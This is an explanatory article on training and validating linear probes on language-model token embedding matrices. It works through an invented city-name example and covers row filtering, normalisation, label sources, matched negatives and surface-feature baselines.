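# Linear Probing of Token Embedding Matrices: Building, Training and Validating a Concept Classifier

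## The token embedding matrix and the question a linear probe asks of it

Linear probing tests what information a neural network's vectors (lists of numbers) carry. A researcher takes vectors from the network, labels each one by whether the thing it represents has a given property, and trains a very simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier labels new cases correctly, that is evidence that the vectors carry the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two studies from 2015, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers later turned to the vectors that a network computes while it processes a sentence. Probing the token embedding matrix returns to the simpler case of fixed vectors, since the matrix is a table that stores one learned vector for each piece of text in a language model's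 vocabulary.

### Tokens and their vectors

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares ways of splitting text into tokens, using the example sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Treating every character as a token gives 36 tokens, which makes texts very long. Treating every word as a token gives seven, but the model then needs a huge vocabulary and has no token for a new word. Current models use subwords. Common words get their own tokens, fragments such as "ing" and "pre" cover much of the rest, and single characters cover whatever remains.

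The vocabulary is the complete list of V tokens, each with an ID from 1 to V. The ID is only a label, and its size has no meaning. The model uses it to look up the token's row in the token embedding matrix E, which has V rows and d columns, and then calculates with the d learned numbers in that row. (Phuong and Hutter use the transpose, with one column per token.) RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 50,257 rows of 4,096, or about 206 million numbers.

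A toy table, with invented numbers, has V = 4 and d = 3:

| ID | Token | Row of E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) |
| 2 | table | (0.9, 0.1, −0.3) |
| 3 | ing | (−0.4, 0.6, 0.0) |
| 4 | Oslo | (0.3, −0.8, 0.4) |

A program can fetch the vector for Oslo by reading row 4 of E. It can also write Oslo as a one-hot vector, (0, 0, 0, 1), with a 1 in the position of its ID and 0 everywhere else, and multiply that by E. The first coordinate of the product is 0 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.9 + 0 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Computing the other two the same way gives (0.3, −0.8, 0.4), which is row 4. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, proves that this works for any token, because every term in the sum has a factor of 0 except the one from the token's own row.

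So the lookup table is an ordinary linear layer, and training adjusts it as it adjusts any other weights. Quigley's algebra also shows which rows a training step corrects through the lookup, namely those of the tokens that occurred in that batch of text. (Models that reuse E as the output matrix, the table that scores each possible next token, correct the other rows too.)

A token's row in the embedding matrix is the same in every text. If "Phoenix" is a single token, it enters the model with the same vector whether the sentence is about Arizona or a mythical bird. The model's layers then mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so the vector they compute at that position, the hidden state, differs from one sentence to the next. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) call the initial vector the static embedding and the hidden state the contextualised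 embedding. The two can differ greatly. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes got worse at recovering the input token from the hidden state as depth increased, and did worst around the middle of the network.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that one attraction of studying E is that it consists of weights. A pattern in E therefore does not depend on which sentences the researcher fed in. The drawback is that E provides less data. A researcher who probes hidden states can collect a thousand vectors for Phoenix from a thousand sentences, but E has only one.

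### How a concept could get into the table

A language model is trained to predict tokens from the text around them, without labels for which tokens are cities. Concepts found in E are usually explained as a result of this training. City names appear after "flights to" and "the mayor of", where verbs and punctuation marks mostly don't. According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If the model predicts best when it treats two tokens alike, training favors similar vectors for them.

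Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, turned this into a theorem. Take two tokens whose vectors lie a distance D apart. Let H be the Hellinger distance between the contexts in which the two tokens occur, a measure that runs from 0 (identical contexts) to 1 (no overlap). Let ε be the model's average prediction error and p the frequency of the rarer token. Then, under some regularity conditions,

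√(1 − exp(−c·D²)) ≤ H + √(ε/p)

for some positive constant c. If the contexts match and the prediction error is tiny, the right side is near 0, which forces D to be near 0 as well. Wang proved a matching bound in the other direction, so that tokens with very different contexts must keep their distance.

The last term makes the bound weak for rare tokens. The left side can never exceed 1, so once ε is as large as p, the inequality allows any distance. For a city name that makes up one token in 100,000, the prediction error must be below 0.00001 for the theorem to guarantee anything. The theorem also concerns the vectors in the prediction head, which are the rows of E only in models that use the same table for embedding and prediction. It is therefore more useful for explaining the mechanism than for guaranteeing a result for any particular token.

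The measurements are more encouraging than the bound. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted RoBERTa's rows into 200 clusters by distance alone, with no labels, and listed 67 clusters that clearly grouped tokens by meaning, such as body parts, clothing and family relations. They named one of these clusters "Cities", and the five tokens nearest its centre were Chicago, Philadelphia, California, Boston and Toronto. California is a state, but it presumably falls in this cluster because people write about it in much the way they write about Chicago.

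Linear probes test for directions, which are a stronger kind of structure than clusters, and there is evidence for directions too. Kozlowski and colleagues took ten pairs of antonyms for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, and averaged the differences between the paired vectors to get one direction per scale. They then measured how closely the vectors of 301 words in Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, lined up with each direction. These measurements correlated with survey respondents' ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. In a smaller example, the blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that the average difference between the vectors of countries and their capitals explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, against 0.25% for a random vector. These directions capture real structure, but only part of the variation.

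### What the probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, the bias:

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The probe classifies the token as having the concept if the total is positive and as lacking it if the total is negative. In a LessWrong post, Matthew Watkins and Joseph Bloom described training probes of this kind on GPT-J's token vectors. Each probe had 4,096 weights and a bias.

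On the toy table, the weights w = (0, −1, 1) with b = −1 pick out the two cities. Paris gets 1.0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and Oslo gets 0.2, while "table" gets −1.4 and "ing" gets −1.6.

The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in 4,096. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, because subtracting the equations for any two points on it cancels b and leaves w with a dot product of 0 with the step between them. *Linear Predictors, Part 1* (2022), a set of Duke University course notes, derives the signed distance of a point from the boundary as (w·x + b)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the toy case ‖w‖ is about 1.41, so Oslo lies only 0.14 inside the city half of the space, and "table" lies 0.99 outside it.

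Changing b shifts the boundary without rotating it. Multiplying both w and b by ten leaves every classification the same, so only the direction of w matters, which is why researchers speak of a probe direction.

### An invented example: city names

The following example and its numbers are invented. A model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each with a 4,096-dimensional vector, so its embedding matrix is about the size of GPT-J's. A researcher wants to know whether the token vectors encode the concept "city", and picks 300 tokens that name cities and 300 that don't. The work has four steps.

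1. Extract: copy the 600 rows out of E, unchanged.
2. Label: mark the city names 1 (the positive class) and the other tokens 0 (the negative class).
3. Train: let an algorithm find a w and b that classify 480 of the tokens well, 240 from each class.
4. Validate: apply the finished probe to the remaining 120 tokens, 60 from each class, which played no part in the training.

Suppose the probe classifies 54 of the 60 held-out cities and 9 of the 60 other tokens as cities. Accuracy is the share of all tokens it classified correctly, (54 + 51)/120, or 87.5%. Precision is the share of the tokens it called cities that are cities, 54 out of 63, or 85.7%. Recall is the share of the cities that it found, 54 out of 60, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 87.8%, and is low whenever either of them is low. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance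 that a randomly picked city gets a higher w·x + b than a randomly picked non-city, so it depends on how all the tokens rank and cannot be calculated from these counts.

Because the two classes are the same size, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%, so an accuracy of 87.5% is easy to interpret. Accuracy on the full vocabulary would be hard to interpret. If the 300 cities were the only ones among the 50,000 tokens, a probe that classified every token as a non-city would be 99.4% accurate with a recall of zero.

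### What "the concept is encoded" can mean

After a result like that, it would be natural to say that the model's token vectors encode the concept "city". Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probe scores to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of its information, often without defining these terms.

The claim that the embedding matrix E encodes a concept is worth testing only if it means more than that the information is somewhere in the vectors. As long as no two rows of E are identical, each row identifies its token, and anyone who knows the token can look up anything about it. In that sense, E encodes every property of its tokens. The word "encodes" is also used for three different, narrower claims.

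The first is that the labelled tokens are linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts all 300 cities on one side and all 300 other tokens on the other. Quigley tested this on GloVe and word2vec, two older tables of word vectors with 300 dimensions, and "city" was separable in both. But when vectors have many dimensions, words can be separable by chance. In one of the test sets, with about 530 words and 76 properties, every property was separable in the real vectors and also in tables of random numbers.

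A stronger claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe trained on some tokens also works on tokens it has not seen. Quigley's random tables fail this test. Their median held-out error was 1.03, against 0.85 for GloVe and 0.89 for word2vec, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. Decodability does not require separability either, because a few awkward words can prevent a perfect division while barely raising the prediction error. Among the noun categories in Quigley's larger test set, "district" and "administrative district" had the lowest held-out errors in GloVe, yet no flat boundary divided either of them perfectly.

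Testing on unseen tokens has a particular advantage with the embedding matrix E because each token occurs in it only once, so memorising the label for Boston does not directly help a probe classify Toronto. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probes hidden states, where the same word can recur in many sentences, so it has to allow for probes that merely memorise each word's label. Whether a property can be decoded still depends on the kind of probe, and *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) includes this in its definition of decodability. A more flexible classifier may decode a property that a linear one cannot, so a failed linear probe does not show that the property is absent.

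The most ambitious claim is that the model uses the concept. By Su and Zhang's definition, a model uses a property if changing that property while holding the rest fixed changes the output. They show that a property can be perfectly decodable and still unused. In their example, a representation consists of two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the system outputs the sign of Z. A probe can read M without error, but changing M never changes the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a less clear-cut case in a language model. The features best aligned with the direction of a probe that separates true from false statements were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

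Even when a property is easy to decode from token vectors, it can remain unclear whether the model uses it, as with token length. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that a simple linear regression on token vectors recovers the number of characters in each token very cleanly. One reader removed the length direction from the vectors of Pythia-70M, a small open model, expecting to disrupt its ability to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. This had little or no effect. A reply in the same thread reported that intervening on the length direction had mattered a lot in another model.

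## Extracting the vectors

In the city example, the first step was to copy 600 rows out of the token embedding matrix E, which takes a few lines of code. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a standard tool for running open models, the function `get_input_embeddings` returns the layer that holds E. The harder part is checking that this is the right matrix and that every copied row fairly represents a token the model learned in training.

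### Input matrix or output matrix

Besides E, a language model has an output matrix U, which it uses to predict the next token. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state h with that token's row of U. An untied model learns E and U separately, while a tied model uses the same matrix for both.

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) derives the updates for both tables and shows that training changes them differently. Suppose the text so far is "flights to" and the next token is "Oslo". Only the rows for "flights" and "to" change in E, but every row changes in U. If the model gave Oslo a probability of 0.1 and Paris 0.2, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η adds 0.9ηh to Oslo's row and subtracts 0.2ηh from Paris's. It also subtracts ηh times the token's probability from every other row. In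 a tied model, each row gets the sum of its input and output updates.

The output updates dominate this sum, at least early in training. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) trained a tied version of OLMo-1B, an open model, and found that about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared table in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. It also compared a fully trained tied OLMo-1B with an untied one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After the tables were aligned with the best linear mapping, the tied rows had an average similarity of 0.72 to the untied model's output rows and 0.53 to its input rows. The two models had trained on different versions of the same dataset, but the other model pairs tested showed the same pattern.

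A probe on a tied table therefore tests what helps the model predict a token more than what helps it read one. This applies to some of the evidence in the previous section, since RoBERTa and Gemma 3 are both tied. GPT-J, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion up, so comparing probe scores for a small and a large Qwen3 model also means comparing a tied table with an untied one.

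In an untied model, E is the matrix to probe for the information available to the model when it first reads a token. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found that a token's rows in E and U are nearly perpendicular in untied models, so a probe direction from E can't simply be reused on U.

### Which rows to leave out

GPT-J's table has 50,400 rows, but its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) has only 50,257 tokens. The other 143 rows are padding. *LLaCO* (2026), which measured the embedding matrices of eight models, dropped rows without a tokenizer entry, rows of practically zero length, and special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text.

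*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes two more kinds of unsuitable row. Some tokens are byte fragments. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, "é" takes two bytes, and a token may hold only one of them, which leaves nothing readable to label. Other tokens are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them. To find these, a researcher turns each token into text, tokenizes that text and checks whether the same ID comes back.

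Under-trained tokens are harder to spot because they look like ordinary text. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string can get its own token but rarely appear in training. Its row then reflects the random starting values more than anything learned about the token.

Land and Bartolo look for these tokens in the weights. In an untied model, a row of E that gets no corrections stays at its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training includes weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step. Short rows are therefore suspicious. In a tied model the output updates push all the unused tokens in a similar direction, so the test is how closely a row lines up with the average of some tokens known to be unused. (*From Where Words Come*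 (2026) made sure of having such tokens by reserving three in each model it trained.)

Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. In GPT-J, 200 of the 999 candidates met this criterion. The top 2% seems to include most of the under-trained tokens. When they tested nearly all of OLMo v1.7's vocabulary, they found 191, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone.

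Two hundred tokens are 0.4% of GPT-J's vocabulary, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one of them. They matter more when a researcher draws one of the classes from rare or odd-looking strings.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher count, classing 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B as glitch tokens because the model failed to repeat them, spell them or count their characters. That test is too broad for this purpose, because a model can miscount the letters of a token whose vector is well trained. Removing every token the model misspells before probing for spelling would also favour the tokens on which the probe is most likely to succeed.

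The last step is to decide how to handle variants of a word. "cat", " cat" with a leading space and "Cat" can be three tokens with three separate rows, and these rows tend to lie close together. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) looked up the nearest neighbours of words such as "run" in six models. For two word families free of tokenizer artefacts, about two thirds of the five nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation.

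Held-out accuracy can be badly inflated when different forms of the same word fall on both sides of the split. Suppose the 300 city tokens are really 150 cities, each with and without a leading space. If 240 of the 300 are in the training set, the other form of a held-out token has a 240/299 chance, or about 80%, of being in training. The probe can then classify " Boston" correctly because it was trained on "Boston". One remedy is to keep a single form of each word, usually the one with the leading space, since that is how words appear in the middle of a sentence. Another is to keep all the forms but put those of the same word on the same side of the split.

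### Words split into several tokens

Many words have no row in E. A tokenizer might keep " Boston" whole and break " Ouagadougou" into four or five pieces, which the model has to combine as it processes the text. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied where this happens in Llama 2 7B. They took the hidden state at a word's last piece, fed it back to the model as if it were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from around layers 5 to 7, the model repeated up to 64% of words correctly. For 22.6% of words, it failed at every layer. So the model often has a vector for the whole word, but it is a hidden state rather than a row of E.

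The usual solution is to drop words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. This keeps the data clean but narrows the claim the results can support, because tokenizers mostly keep only frequent strings whole. A city probe built this way covers well-known cities whose names are common in the training text, which for most models is mainly English. Its accuracy is weak evidence about cities with rarer names, such as Ouagadougou.

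Averaging the pieces' vectors keeps the word in the dataset but creates a vector the model never uses. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "patrolling", which Llama 2 splits into "pat" and "rolling". Neither the pieces nor their average has much to do with police work.

Averaging also introduces patterns. Suppose two words share a piece s and each has one other piece, a or b, where all three pieces are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The averages are (s + a)/2 and (s + b)/2. Their dot product is 1/4 and each has a squared length of 1/2, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, even though a and b are perpendicular. A probe could therefore do well on city names by detecting shared pieces such as " San" or "ville". The averages are also shorter than the original vectors, 0.71 instead of 1, so if a larger share of the cities than of the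 other words are split into pieces, length alone will help separate the classes. Probing hidden states is a better option for multi-piece words, but it is a different experiment.

### The shape of the token cloud

The blog post *Mapping the semantic void* found that GPT-J's token vectors all have lengths between about 1.74 and 2.24. Their mean lies 1.72 from the origin, so they are not spread evenly around it. Most of the vectors are between 0.9 and 1.1 from that mean.

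These numbers are consistent with each other. Each vector is the mean μ plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero, so the average squared length of the vectors is ‖μ‖² plus the average squared deviation. For GPT-J that is about 1.72² + 1.00² = 3.96, which gives a typical length of 1.99.

About three quarters of a typical vector's squared length comes from the mean, which is the same for every token. If two unrelated tokens' deviations from the mean are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of their vectors is 2.96/3.96, or about 0.75. A researcher who saw that figure for "Oslo" and "table" might think the model represents them as related, but nearly all of the similarity comes from the shared mean.

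The narrow range of distances is unsurprising because, as commenters on the post pointed out, vectors scattered randomly in thousands of dimensions all lie at similar distances from any fixed point. The exceptions are more informative. About 1,000 tokens lie less than 0.9 from the mean, some as close as 0.06, and about 500 lie more than 1.1 from it. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and similar tokens are among the closest. A token that barely deviates from the mean still has about the same length as the mean, so the suspicious lengths in GPT-J are near 1.7, not near 0.

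*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes the mean's movement away from the origin to the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. In the "flights to" example, Oslo's output row changed by +0.9ηh, and the changes to all the other rows added up to −0.9ηh. These changes cancel, so plain gradient descent leaves the mean where it was. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each row's update according to the size of its recent gradients. This enlarges the updates for rare tokens, so the changes no longer cancel.

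In their smaller experiments with GPT-2-style models trained with Adam, the mean vector's length was 63% to 82% of the average vector length. This fell to between 1% and 3% when they gave all the rows a common scale. But the argument concerns output updates, so it doesn't explain the offset in GPT-J, whose input matrix is separate.

Many newer models have no such offset. In the eight models that *LLaCO* measured, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the average cosine similarity between tokens was between 0.016 and 0.030. Shravan found 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, a small tied model. Guha surveyed dozens of models and found that nearly all of those with high average similarity were tied, though a few were untied. GPT-J's figures are a poor guide to a new model's average similarity, which takes only a minute to measure.

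### Vector length and token frequency

Vector length can depend on how often a token occurs, but the relationship differs between models, even in sign. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found correlations between length and frequency of −0.47 to −0.66 under Adam, so common tokens tended to have shorter vectors. With their modified optimizer and the same data, the correlations were +0.77 to +0.87. Land and Bartolo found that rarer tokens had shorter input rows in OLMo v1.7 across the whole range of frequencies. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) found that length was flat from the most common tokens to the rarest in a diffusion language model.

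Frequency can also affect a vector's direction, as with the unused tokens that drift the same way in a tied table. It may affect noise as well. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared training checkpoints of the Pythia and SmolLM2 models and found that the vectors of rare tokens moved more. A rare token's final vector may therefore depend more on when training stopped.

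The names of well-known cities occur more often than randomly chosen tokens, so a probe can score well by detecting frequency. The main defence against this is to match the classes on frequency and length when choosing the tokens.

That requires token frequencies, and developers rarely publish their training text. For models that use GPT-2's tokenizer, such as GPT-J, the token ID is a rough substitute for frequency. This kind of tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging common combinations first, so low IDs tend to go to common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between ID and frequency in 9 billion tokens of web text.

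### Centring, scaling and normalising

The simplest choice is to leave the vectors as they are, which often works for an ordinary linear probe. Researchers sometimes transform them first, and the common transformations have quite different effects.

Centring subtracts the mean μ from every vector. It doesn't change what a linear probe can do, because

w·x + b = w·(x − μ) + (b + w·μ)

After centring, the same weights give the same scores if w·μ is added to the bias. In the toy table of the previous section, the mean of the four rows is (0.25, −0.275, 0.15). With w = (0, −1, 1), w·μ is 0.425, so the bias goes from −1 to −0.575, and Oslo's score is 0.2 before and after. Centring matters when the probe has no bias, because its boundary must then pass through the origin, which in GPT-J is well outside the cloud of embeddings. It also affects cosine similarities and can help training reach a good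 solution sooner.

Scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across tokens, so that all coordinates vary equally. A probe can undo this too, by multiplying each weight by the same standard deviation. In practice, scaling usually changes the result because most training methods penalise large weights. Before scaling, a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to have any influence, and the penalty discourages that. After scaling, the penalty no longer puts that coordinate at a disadvantage, whether it carries signal or noise. To use the probe direction in the model's own space, the researcher has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate.

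Normalising divides each vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1. Because the divisor differs from token to token, a linear probe generally cannot undo this by changing its weights and bias. The probe can no longer use the vector's original length, including any information it carried about token frequency, but it can still use the vector's direction.

GPT-J's raw vectors all have similar lengths, so normalising them changes little. After centring, however, their lengths range from 0.06 to 1.3, and normalising magnifies the shortest about 17 times. This can make a vector that may be only leftover noise from an under-trained token as long as any other. Under-trained tokens should therefore be removed before normalising.

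## Choosing the positive and negative tokens

A probe learns "city" only from the two lists of labelled tokens, so any difference between the lists can help it separate them, whether or not that difference has to do with cities. *Towards Interpretable, Data-derived Distributional Semantic Representations for Reasoning* (Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen, 2019) gives the example of a probe for "red" whose positive words are all red fruits and whose negative words are all green garden plants. The probe would probably score well, but the fruits are also sweet, and many are berries, so the same lists would give the same score in a study of sweetness.

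The lists therefore serve as the working definition of the concept, and the score applies only to the concept as they define it. For cities, the researcher has to decide whether to count " Singapore", which is also a country, and " Brooklyn", which is part of a city. It is best to write these rules down before training, because the researcher may be tempted to drop awkward tokens after seeing them lower the score.

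### Where the labels come from

Labels based on spelling are the most reliable because a program can read them off the token's text without error. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, kept the tokens containing only letters, with or without a leading space, which left 42,875 of the 50,256 in their tokenizer. A program could then mark which of these contain an "a", a "b" and so on.

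The researcher needs an outside source to label tokens by meaning, such as a dictionary for parts of speech or a gazetteer (a list of place names) for cities. These sources tend to include even rare meanings of a word. For example, a full gazetteer of the United States includes Normal, Illinois, and Enterprise, Alabama, but " Normal" and " Enterprise" don't belong on a list of city tokens. Setting a minimum population removes most such cases.

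WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of categories, can supply many concepts at once. Quigley looked up GloVe's most frequent words, kept 6,271 nouns, and used the WordNet categories that contained between 30 and 500 of them. This gave 171 labelled concepts without hand labelling. But the hierarchy sorts things by kind, so it is little help with properties such as being red or dangerous.

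Property norms fill that gap by collecting the properties people write down when asked to describe something. For the CSLB norms, researchers showed each of 638 concepts to 30 people and published every property that at least two of them listed. People leave out many properties, though, often because they are too obvious to mention.

Asking about each property directly avoids this. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, asked crowd workers whether a property applied to a word. They treated the answers "yes" and "mostly" as positive and "no" as negative, and left out "possibly". Ratings on a scale, like the survey ratings that Kozlowski and colleagues used for kind–cruel and other pairs, can also be turned into two classes by keeping only the two ends. Leaving out the middle makes the labels more reliable and the task easier,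 but the resulting accuracy doesn't apply to borderline words.

Language models can also do the labelling. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label thousands of sentences for concepts such as ambition and envy. The prompt was revised until the model's labels matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. The same approach would work for tokens, but the remaining label errors would lower the probe's measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a probe that classifies 95% of tokens correctly will match only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the labels.

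Systematic errors are worse because they can raise the score. If the labelling model marks every Spanish-sounding place name as a city, the probe can learn the same error, and the test will count its mistakes as correct. Checking the 120 test tokens by hand takes about an hour and removes these errors from the test labels, but not from the training labels.

### Ambiguous words and missing labels

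" Reading", " Nice" and " Mobile" are names of cities but also ordinary English words with a capital letter. Each token has a single row in E, which reflects all its uses in the training text. In most models, the row for " Reading" probably reflects reading books more than the city in Berkshire. Labelling the token as either a positive or a negative example of a city therefore adds a wrong example.

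The simplest solution is to drop ambiguous words. Quigley kept only the WordNet nouns with a single sense, which improved the scores. With property norms, Quigley had to merge senses instead. The norms have separate entries for the animal "bat" and the baseball "bat", but the word has only one vector, so Quigley gave that vector the properties of both.

Dictionaries also differ on which words are ambiguous. Sommerauer and colleagues found that nouns with a single sense in the Longman dictionary averaged about two senses in WordNet. A common token with one listed sense is a fairly safe choice, but its vector may still reflect more than one meaning.

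Another option is to keep ambiguous words out of training and use them as a separate test. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained probes on words that were only animals or only foods, then tested them on a set that included words such as "chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey", which can be either. They had expected the probes to detect both senses. The animal probe reached an F1 of 0.88, but the food probe only 0.36. Looking at individual words, they found that the probes had recognised only the dominant sense. A researcher who keeps ambiguous tokens in training is therefore better off labelling them by their more common meaning.

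Property norms can omit true properties, so a missing label does not make a concept a negative example. Sommerauer and colleagues found that 18 of the 36 concepts listed as birds in the CSLB norms were not listed as animals. Treating every unlisted concept as a negative would put those 18 birds in the wrong class when training an "animal" probe. Quigley treated unlisted properties as false, but noted that this was an assumption rather than something recorded in the norms.

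Some missing labels can be inferred from existing ones. Sommerauer and Fokkens did this by implication (a bird is an animal) and by exclusion (food has no wheels), then checked the results by hand. This produced correct labels but a lopsided dataset. Nearly all the negatives for "has wheels" were foods, animals and plants, so a probe could do well by recognising vehicles instead of wheels.

The effect of missing labels depends on where the negatives come from. Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains 400 city names, but the researcher's list has only 300 of them. If she draws 300 negatives at random from the other 49,700 tokens, she can expect 0.6 unlisted cities among them, which is harmless. If she draws them from 2,000 capitalised names that include the missing 100, she can expect 15, or 5% of the negative class, so harder negatives need more careful checking.

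### Why random negatives make the test too easy

In the invented city example, the probe classified 87.5% of the held-out tokens correctly. If the negatives were a random sample of the vocabulary, most would be lower-case words, fragments, numbers and punctuation, and perhaps 9 of the 60 in the test set would start with a capital letter. A rule that labels every capitalized token a city would then classify all 60 cities and 51 of the 60 negatives correctly. Its accuracy would be 92.5%, higher than the probe's, even though it uses no information about what the tokens mean.

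The probe receives only the token's vector, not its letters, but the contexts in which a token occurs leave traces of properties such as spelling in that vector. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025) reports probes trained on 80% of the token vectors from several models and tested on the other 20%. Every probe predicted word frequency and features such as part of speech better than chance. If the two classes differ in any of these properties, a probe can use the difference to separate them.

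Good negatives resemble the positives in everything except the concept. If the concept is cities, the negatives could be the names of people, companies and rivers. Few rivers have a token of their own, so countries and regions can provide more.

1. Collect the candidates and remove any that are also cities, such as " Lincoln" and " Jackson".
2. Require the same leading space, capital letter, part of speech and language as the cities. Language matters because a large vocabulary contains many pieces of German, Russian or Chinese words, which are easy to tell from English city names.
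3. Sort the cities into, say, five bands by frequency and three by number of characters, which gives 15 groups.
4. From the candidates in each group, draw as many negatives as there are cities in it.

If a group has 30 cities and only 22 candidates, the researcher can widen the band, drop eight cities, or accept unequal classes and weight them in training to compensate. Sato and Sasano matched their classes on token length because a ten-letter token is far more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one. Short tokens also tend to be common function words, so length also correlates with frequency and meaning. Matching lowered their probes' accuracy by a few points.

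Each type of negative rules out a different shortcut, so errors are worth reporting separately for each type. Suppose the 60 matched negatives in the test set are 42 people and companies and 18 rivers, countries and regions. A new probe correctly labels 51 of the 60 cities, but it also labels 2 of the people and companies and 10 of the other places as cities. Its accuracy is (51 + 48)/120, or 82.5%, but it rejects 95% of the people and companies and only 44% of the other places, so it has mostly learned to recognise place names.

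The hardest negatives are the tokens whose vectors lie closest to the positives. To find them, Sommerauer and colleagues averaged the vectors of words that clearly had a property and collected the 200 words nearest to that average. These included negatives such as "penguin" for flying and "heroine" for dangerous. It is safer to search the embedding table of a model other than the one being tested, because picking negatives that lie near the cities in E makes the probe's task in E artificially hard.

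Negatives can be matched too closely to the positives. Negatives for a "noun" probe can't be matched on part of speech, because that is the concept being probed. And if a probe is trained only to tell cities from other names, its direction may give any score to tokens such as " table" or "ing", which were not in its training data. Including some ordinary tokens among the negatives prevents this, but researchers need to report the results for these tokens separately, because they are easy to classify correctly and raise the average.

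### A baseline with only surface features

Matching is never perfect, so the researcher should check how well the labels can still be predicted without the vectors by training a second classifier on surface features alone: whether the token has a leading space and a capital letter, its number of characters, its frequency, its part of speech and its language. This classifier uses the same training tokens, test tokens and labels as the probe.

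The important number is the gap between the two. In the invented example, the results might be:

| Negatives | Surface baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Matched names | 55% | 82.5% |

The probe is less accurate with matched names than with random tokens, but the result is much better evidence because the probe beats the baseline by 27.5 points. The baseline does little better than guessing with matched names, whereas it outscores the probe with random tokens.

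The baseline needs features in a form that a linear classifier can use. If city tokens tend to be of medium length, a linear classifier that gets length as a single number can't separate them from both shorter and longer tokens, because its score can only rise or fall with length. Giving each length band its own yes-or-no feature fixes this. If the baseline's accuracy stays well above 50% after matching, its largest weights show which feature still needs better matching. The baseline covers only the features the researcher thought of.

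### A property or general similarity?

Even when the positive and negative tokens are perfectly matched on surface features, a probe can succeed by relying on general similarity between words. Words for birds lie close together in most tables, so a probe for "can fly" might only detect whether a word names a bird. Sommerauer and Fokkens designed their study to distinguish between a probe that detects the property itself and one that relies on general similarity. They used word2vec, an older table of word vectors.

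They compared two ways of deciding whether a word has a property. One was logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. They trained it on all the labelled words except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every word. The other used only overall similarity. It averaged the vectors of the positive words, again leaving out the test word, and called the nearest 100 to 1,000 words positive, with whichever cut-off worked best for the property. (They also tried a small neural network, which mostly did about as well as the linear probe.)

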